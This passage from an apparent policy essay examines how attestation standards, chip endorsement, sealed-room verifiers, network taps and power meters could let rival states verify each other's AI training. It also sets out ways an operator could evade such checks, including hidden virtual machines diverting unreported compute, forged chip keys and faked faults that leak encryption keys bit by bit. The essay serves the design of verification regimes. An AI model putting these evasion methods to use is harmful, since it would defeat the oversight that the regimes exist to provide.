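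Flexibility probably helped to win those votes. Microsoft's *Governments recognize the importance of TPM 2.0 through ISO adoption* (2015) praised the design for letting users choose and replace algorithms within one framework, and the algorithms it supports include Chinese ones. The same flexibility worried DIN, because a standard with many options guarantees less. AI negotiators could also win broader support by making more of a format optional, but they would then need a separate profile fixing the options that inspections depend on. DIN suggested a similar profile for the TPM in general-purpose computers, which would guarantee the owner's control.

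China voted for the text of TPM 2.0 but continued to develop the TCM, so its vote was not a decision to trust the product. ISO also says that the standard doesn't define a level of assurance, so it doesn't indicate how well a particular chip resists attack.

International approval also slows later changes. ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 11889-1* (2026) records that a third edition of ISO/IEC 11889 reached the draft stage on 21 July 2026. That was 11 years after the vote on the second. Attestation formats that still change every few months would be poor candidates for this route today. The Entity Attestation Token is more stable, and the Linux Foundation has experience with the procedure. Its SPDX format for listing software components became ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021.

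### Would a vote between countries be fairer?

A government that distrusts industry groups might prefer ISO and IEC, where countries vote through national standards bodies, or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency whose members include governments. Approval by these bodies gives a standard authority that no company can confer, but the process is still political, as China found with WAPI, its encryption standard for wireless networks.

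In 2006 ISO members rejected WAPI, China's wireless encryption standard, in favour of 802.11i, which an American-led group had developed. TVTechnology's *Chinese encryption technology rejected* reported that only eight of 25 members supported WAPI. It would have needed 19 to reach 75 per cent. *China's Wireless Encryption Standard Rejected* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2006) reported that members who voted against WAPI were concerned that China had developed it behind closed doors and released too little information about it. A Chinese standards official said countries' relations with the United States had also influenced their votes, and the Chinese group behind WAPI accused its opponents of "dirty tricks". Some members complained about intense lobbying during the five-month ballot, according to InformationWeek.

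The technical objection was fair, since nobody can properly review a security design that its developers keep partly secret. But the Chinese complaint isn't implausible, and both explanations could be true. American officials now make similar complaints about their rivals. The Commerce Department's 2024 rule refers to adversarial countries that coordinate and subsidize work in international standards bodies to benefit their own companies.

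China's position in these bodies is also stronger than it was in 2006. DIN's *Deutschland bleibt weltweit führend beim Engagement in der internationalen Normung* reports that China has doubled its share of the secretariats that organize committees' work, although Germany still has the largest share in ISO, at 17.1 per cent. An American government might therefore be less comfortable with a formal body than with the IETF, where its companies are strong, while a Chinese government might be more comfortable with the formal body.

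Formal voting also poorly suits an agreement between two rivals, because each country has one vote and the committee could approve a text over the objections of the United States or China, as it did over Germany's. The parties to an AI agreement would still need to consent to the text. ISO approval would be most useful for bringing in other countries later, or for making the format look less like it belongs to one side.

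### How far does openness answer the suspicion?

The main argument for using these standards is that rival states and their companies have already taken part in making them. China, Russia and the United States all voted for TPM 2.0, and Huawei has stayed in the consortium despite American restrictions. The texts are also public, so a government can keep using the version it has reviewed, whatever the standards body later decides.

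Critics can also point to the TPM. IT Pro's *Windows 8 could be NSA Trojan, German government warns* relays a report by the newspaper *Die Zeit*, based on German ministry documents from 2012. Germany's attempts to influence the TPM were reportedly "simply rebuffed", while the US National Security Agency (NSA) was apparently asked for its approval. An expert quoted by *Die Zeit* thought the NSA could easily compromise computers with a TPM, and that China could too if it made the chips. These second-hand reports show that even an ally could feel excluded from an industry group's decisions, though they don't demonstrate a back door in the TPM.

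A better-documented case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose its constants might be able to predict its output. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had planted this weakness, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014. The method was in an ISO/IEC standard as well as an American one, so a vote between countries had not kept it out. Publication helped because outsiders could study the method and warn others, but NIST took seven years to act.

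Most attestation specifications are less exposed to this kind of sabotage. A token format mostly specifies where each piece of information goes, and engineers on both sides can read it line by line. Hidden weaknesses are more likely in the signature algorithm, the random numbers used to generate the key, and the chip that stores the key. Rival states could reasonably share the format and each review the algorithms for themselves. The chips would remain a problem even if both sides jointly controlled the keys, because neither can easily inspect the other's chips.

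DIN's complaint about control is harder to answer, because inspection depends on the feature DIN objected to. If the owner of an AI server could switch off its attestation or override its keys, the inspector would learn only what the owner chose to reveal. Openness lets a state see exactly how much control it would give up, but doesn't reduce that loss. The state might accept the loss on a limited number of declared AI servers, especially if its rival accepted the same terms. It would be much less likely to accept it on every government computer, which is what Germany feared from the TPM.

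## What would an agreement have to build on top?

The IETF's attestation architecture describes several roles but leaves its users to decide who fills them. In a commercial cloud, contracts and reputations settle most of this, but states that distrust each other would have to negotiate who fills each role.

| Role | Who fills it in a commercial cloud | Who could fill it between distrustful states |
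|---|---|---|
| Attester | The cloud company's server | The inspected party's declared AI servers, perhaps with separate monitoring devices |
| Endorser | The chip maker | The chip maker and a second signatory, such as the inspecting party |
| Reference-value provider | The chip maker for firmware, and the software supplier or customer for the rest | Both parties, after each has built and measured the same software |
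| Verifier | The chip maker, the cloud company or the customer | Each party separately, or both together where the data are secret |
| Relying Party | The customer | The inspecting party |
| Policy owner | The customer | Both parties, with two signatures for every change |

The Relying Party is the easiest role to fill, since in a mutual agreement each state would inspect the other's servers. The Endorser is much harder to fill, because the company that vouches for a chip may answer to the government under inspection. If the United States and China agreed to inspect each other, Chinese inspectors at an American data centre would have to rely on NVIDIA to vouch for its own chips, and American inspectors at a Chinese one might have to rely on Huawei. If the Chinese data centre used NVIDIA chips, the American inspectors would find the Endorser more credible, but the operator would have reason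 to fear a back door.

Commercial customers rely on the chip maker to stop the cloud company from deceiving them. But Baker and colleagues plan for a case in which a government orders its chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users to work together to deceive the inspectors.

### A second signature on the chip's key

Like someone with a stolen key, whoever can certify new keys can produce valid reports without having a chip, as Gloria Z points out. A chip maker under government pressure could certify keys for thousands of chips that don't exist. It could also give an operator copies of real keys, which would let the operator pass off an ordinary computer as a genuine server running model M.

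Gloria Z suggests spreading the trust by involving more keys. One way to do this would be to add a second Endorsement when the chip is installed:

1. Inspectors watch the installation and record the chip's identity.
2. The chip generates a new signing key internally and proves with its factory key that it did so.
3. The chip maker and the inspecting party each sign a certificate for the new key.
4. Verifiers reject any Evidence that lacks either certificate.

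The chip maker could then no longer pass off nonexistent chips as real, because the inspectors would sign only for chips they had seen. But their signature wouldn't show that a chip was trustworthy, since a hidden function could still leak the new key. The inspecting party would also gain a veto, because it could make legitimate chips fail verification by refusing to sign for them. An agreement would need a deadline for signing, or a neutral party who could sign instead.

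Chip makers usually approve firmware too. Baker and colleagues suggest it may be possible to revoke the maker's key and give this authority to the inspecting party. But sole control would let the inspecting party install spyware, so requiring both sides' approval would be safer.

### How states share passport keys

States already exchange signing-key data to check electronic passports. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the format, which uses the same general type of certificate as secure websites. Each state has a national key that certifies the keys it uses to sign passports. The passport's chip stores the holder's details and photograph, with a signed list of their hashes. A border officer's computer recalculates the hashes, checks the signature and follows the certificates back to the issuing state.

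To do this, border officers need other countries' certificates. The ICAO Public Key Directory, which opened in 2007, collects certificates and lists of revoked ones, so states don't have to exchange them all directly with each other. China and the United States both take part. Each state still decides which national keys to trust, and some publish signed lists of the national certificates they have checked.

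An AI agreement could set up a similar directory for declared chips, approved firmware keys and revoked certificates. If someone extracted a chip's key, every party could learn of the revocation at the same time. The IETF has a draft format for publishing sets of trusted keys, Concise Trust Anchor Stores, so the parties wouldn't need to invent one.

The most important flaw in the passport analogy is that a state is the authority on who its citizens are, so a border officer can rely on its signature for most of what they want to know. In an AI inspection, the inspectors doubt the state's account of its own computers. A government can also give a spy a validly signed passport in a false name. Other states can tolerate this because a false passport admits only one traveller, whereas a forged set of chip keys could hide a training run.

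Passports are also easier to check. A border officer can compare the photograph with the person at the desk, but an inspector can't see inside a chip. Passport data also stay the same for years, while the software on a server can change within minutes. A directory would therefore solve key distribution, but it wouldn't give rivals a reason to believe the statements signed with those keys.

### Can anyone check the chip itself?

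Gloria Z, who worries most about auditing the hardware, thinks engineers can fix most known attacks with enough testing and redesign. But outsiders can't confirm a chip maker's claims while the design, the factory and the supply chain remain secret. She is undecided about who should generate or certify chip keys. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates attestation on AI chips as needing more research and development before governments could use it for verification.

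An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody knows how to image one completely without destroying it, or how to prove that two chips are identical. Inspectors could learn a lot about a few chips by destroying them, but they would have no known way to prove that the chips still in use were the same.

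Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about inspecting random samples of chips. A laboratory would strip a chip layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare the result with the maker's disclosed design. To save time, it could strip several copies to different depths at once, or scan only the security component. Reviewers would also have to examine the design, because a chip that matches it can still have a back door.

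Random sampling is less likely to detect cheating when fewer chips need to be altered. Suppose inspectors destroy 300 randomly chosen chips from a cluster of 5,000 and analyse them perfectly. They would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip if the operator had altered 50, but only a 6 per cent chance if it had altered one. Harack and colleagues warn that one altered chip may be enough to cheat, for instance if it gives an outsider access to the unencrypted data of a whole group of chips. The test would also destroy $9 million of hardware, at the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues use for NVIDIA's H100.

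The analysis could miss some alterations too. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, cites an attack that changes only the chemical treatment of the silicon. It adds no components and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope can hardly detect it. Baker and colleagues cite work suggesting that layer-by-layer analysis can find some subtle alterations, so the method's limits are still uncertain. That uncertainty is a problem for a treaty because an inspector who finds nothing can't say how much the search could have missed.

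Open hardware would at least let both sides study the design. Gloria Z points to OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, which produce open designs for security chips, and says some designs of this kind are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. However, Baker and colleagues note that inspectors would have to confirm that an open security component really controls the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy.

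Rivals could also build chips together, but the leading manufacturers and designers would have to reveal trade secrets that their governments treat as national security matters. Simpler chips are easier to check. Harack and colleagues say laboratories can reliably image single-layer chips with large features, though such chips would be too slow for modern AI. Replacing the existing stock would be expensive in any case. Baker and colleagues put the price of 4 million H100s at $120 billion.

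It would be more practical to leave the AI chips as they are and put the checking into small, slow devices that both sides can take apart. Even these would take time to develop. Work on the verification equipment for the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, began years before the governments signed it.

### Agreeing on measurements and rules

Two parties can agree on reference values for software more easily than they can both come to trust a chip. If both have the source code and the build is reproducible, each can compile the program and check that it gets the same hash. Gloria Z notes that many programs don't yet build identically every time. The parties would need to make the builds of the firmware, the operating system and the serving program reproducible before inspections began.

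For secret software, Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could simulate the start-up of a compliant machine inside a TEE and record the measurements it produces. Neither side would have to accept the chip maker's values, and the operator wouldn't have to show its code. Both sides would still need to trust the TEE, so they should run the simulation on hardware that both guard, not on the cluster under inspection. M's digest could come from the agreed safety test, with both sides signing the digest of the weights that the test program loaded.

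The appraisal policy should be a single file that both parties sign, covering everything from the definition of a training operation to minimum firmware versions. However, requiring two signatures would let either side block an urgent change. If researchers broke firmware version 12 and the operator refused to raise the minimum to 13, the Verifier would have to keep accepting compromised machines. The agreement could let either party suspend a version immediately, while giving the operator a fixed period to install a replacement before its servers counted as non-compliant.

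The parties also need rules for what happens after a failed check. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that a mismatched hash could mean cheating, a random hardware error or a bug in the checking software. The checks won't deter cheating if operators can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will collapse if inspectors treat every bug as a violation. The draft therefore calls for testing beforehand how often and why honest systems fail.

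Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses. The inspecting party could ask for an explanation, open a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks for a particular purpose, request a temporary shutdown of a cluster, or impose a partial penalty. No IETF document covers these steps, and they are more likely to belong in the treaty than in a technical standard.

### Who runs the Verifier?

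For ordinary Evidence, each party can run its own Verifier. Checking a signature requires only public keys, so the server can send the same report to both, and neither side has to accept the other's verdict. Trask and colleagues intended their double-blind tests to work this way too. If the two Verifiers disagree, engineers can compare the policy files and reference values to find out why.

Separate Verifiers don't work when the check needs data that the inspecting party isn't allowed to see, such as users' prompts or M's weights. The working draft solves this without requiring the two sides to trust the same processor. It places at least three small computer clusters in a sealed room inside the data centre: one that the operator trusts, one that the inspecting party trusts and one from a third party. All three receive the same data and perform the same check, and nothing leaves the room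 unless their results agree.

A malicious computer could still hide information in the timing or wavelength of its signal. To prevent this, the operator's equipment converts the outgoing light into an electrical signal and back, and can delay it by a random amount. An optical splitter then sends a copy back to the inspecting party's computer, which confirms that the operator hasn't changed the message. The splitter is made of fused glass fibres and has no electronics, so both sides can inspect it.

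Requiring agreement means that a fault in any one computer can block a result. Suppose three computers perform 10,000 checks a day, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of a fault in any one check. At least one would fail in about 0.3 per cent of checks, blocking about 30 results a day. A malicious computer could also fake faults to send a signal, since each blocked result can reveal one bit of information. Thirty bits a day would be far too slow to leak M's weights, but it could reveal a 256-bit encryption key in nine days. The draft therefore calls for an agreed limit on faults, beyond which the parties investigate.

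Harack and colleagues prefer to do the secret checks in a neutral data centre whose hardware both sides have verified. The operator's own data centre would hash its work as it went along. Later, the operator would encrypt selected data and send it to the neutral site, where the checking program would confirm that it matched the hashes and then test it against the rules. The neutral site would delete the data afterwards.

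A sealed room in every data centre would keep confidential data in the building, but each room is another place from which the data could leak. A single neutral site would be easier to guard, but it would hold secrets from many companies, and the United States and China might struggle to agree on a neutral host country. States that allow data to leave their territory could start with the neutral site, since they would have only one building to secure. They would probably insist on sealed rooms for military systems, if they accepted either arrangement.

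Nuclear arms control offers a modest precedent. Researchers have built systems, such as CIVET and TRIS, that measure radiation from a warhead and show inspectors only a limited result, such as pass or fail. But according to the working draft, three decades of research have produced no mutually trusted electronics for this purpose beyond very simple chips. Checking an AI training run is far more complicated than comparing two radiation spectra. That is a good reason to use several mutually distrusting computers instead of waiting for one that everybody trusts.

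### Watching from outside the chip

A joint Verifier can judge only what it receives. Gloria Z points out that an operator could start a second virtual machine beside the attested one and use it to run another model. A small hidden share of a large cluster would be enough. In her example, each of 10,000 GPUs performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 1 per cent of the total goes unreported:

100 × 10¹⁵ × 10⁷ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

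Ten million seconds is about 116 days. The total would reach the stricter limit in a treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed.

Network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, could help to find such work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway on the link between a data centre and the outside world. The working draft builds on this design and puts taps around smaller groups of servers:

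1. The tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes out of the building. The operator recalculates them to make sure that nothing else has leaked.
2. The operator keeps the original data, or the means to reproduce them exactly.
3. The inspecting party later picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator brings the matching data into the sealed room. If it can't, it fails the check.
5. The computers in the room rerun the work and check whether, for example, the model was on the approved list.

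The inspecting party doesn't need to catch every violation. A state that wants to cheat in secret has to escape every random check, and it will be deterred if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

Choosing where to put the tap means trading ease of monitoring against how much it reveals. According to Baker and colleagues, connections between individual AI chips carry terabytes a second over proprietary hardware, which makes taps there very difficult to install. Connections between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap there could record only a sample of the traffic. The outside link is the easiest to monitor but reveals the least. An operator could bring in training data on a hard drive, train a model and carry the weights out the same way, so guards would have to control what people took in and out.

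Taps can also conflict with confidential computing. If chips encrypt what they exchange, the tap records unreadable data. Baker and colleagues suggest either disclosing keys to a few closely supervised chips or using confidential computing only for occasional tests. Negotiators might have to choose between stronger protection for the operator's data and better monitoring of the cluster, and they should decide before buying equipment.

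Power meters avoid the encryption problem and give an independent estimate of how hard the chips are working. One meter per rack would be cheaper than one per chip, but less precise. Very detailed power readings can leak secrets, as Harack and colleagues note, so operators would prefer averages. A 1 per cent diversion like the one in Gloria Z's example could easily fall within the margin of error.

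Another method fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it at short notice. If the machine returns them correctly and fast enough, its memory has little room for anything else. The test interrupts the operator's work, and according to the working draft, there is no known demonstration that response times can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

Tamper-evident enclosures would protect both the servers and the monitoring devices. Harack and colleagues describe enclosures that range from a rack of chips to a shipping container, with sensors and regular encrypted messages to show that nobody has opened them. If an enclosure stopped sending messages for longer than an agreed time, the operator would have to bring it in for inspection. Chips in large clusters often break, and each repair would need an inspector or a trip to a joint facility. Enclosures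 alone wouldn't stop a determined state, so the working draft also requires cameras, guards and random inspections.

The monitoring devices would need protection against espionage too. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides use the same simple, open design, oversee its manufacture and take apart a random sample. These steps are much more realistic for a tap than for an AI chip. The target in the working draft is to keep the cost of the whole system below 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1 per cent. For 5,000 chips at $30,000 each, those limits would be $15 million and $1.5 million.

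The attestation standards would still be useful with these devices. A tap could itself be an Attester, using an Entity Attestation Token to report its firmware version, its identity and the hashes it has recorded. The inspecting party would then use the IETF's formats on a small device it could examine, and wouldn't have to believe everything the AI chip reported. But most of the system is still a design. Nobody has yet built a fixed-hardware version of the draft's proposed filter for hidden signals, and tapping the high-speed links used in training remains an open engineering problem.

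### A first inventory for minimum requirements

Governments that wanted to write minimum requirements for such a system could start from *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025), which compiles 84 security standards and specifications from 19 organizations and assesses how useful they would be for verifying AI through hardware. The study doesn't set minimum requirements itself.

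It rates 46 of the 84 as highly relevant. Protocols for attestation do especially well, with 94 per cent in the top category. The survey found only one standard for protecting software while it runs, and did not rate it as highly relevant. Coverage also varies with what a regime needs to produce:

| What a regime needs | What existing standards provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Checking software that both sides have approved | Ways to sign and measure code | Procedures for independent or confidential code review |
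| Reliable records of what servers did | TEEs, attestation and protected keys | Formats for tamper-evident activity logs, and rules for sampling and rerunning work |
| Findings that reveal only what the parties agreed | A protected place to run the analysis | Any standard for producing the findings |

The second row matters most for the working draft, which depends on sampling and rerunning work. Two governments could build such a system from standard parts for hashing, signing and attestation, but they would have to write their own rules for how many records to sample, how to rerun the work and when to accept the result.

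Ruiloba Portilla stresses that only 12 of the 84 standards apply specifically to GPUs. This somewhat overstates the gap, because the study classes another 47, including the IETF's attestation architecture and the Entity Attestation Token, as suitable for any kind of processor. The main problem is that nobody has standardized what a GPU should report. The total of 84 also makes the field look more mature than it is, since 12 of the 16 IETF documents on the list were drafts.

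The ratings need an independent check before anyone writes them into law. Ruiloba Portilla used AI services to find, sort and rate the standards, then checked their output. Some explanatory notes in the published list are next to the wrong entries. For example, the note beside SPDM, DMTF's authentication protocol, reads "Core VM isolation tech". An agency could correct such errors in a few weeks by having engineers read the 46 highly rated documents.

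Ruiloba Portilla recommends a minimum standard that combines attestation, secure channels for data entering and leaving the TEE, and logs that auditors can check. He suggests the IETF as a natural place to specify how these fit together, and proposes starting with the main processors that schedule and log the work while GPU standards are still being developed. A domestic regulator could sensibly do this with a cooperative company. Between rivals, however, it would leave the GPUs unmonitored until those standards are ready, so the first version of any agreement would need taps, power meters and inspectors to cover them.
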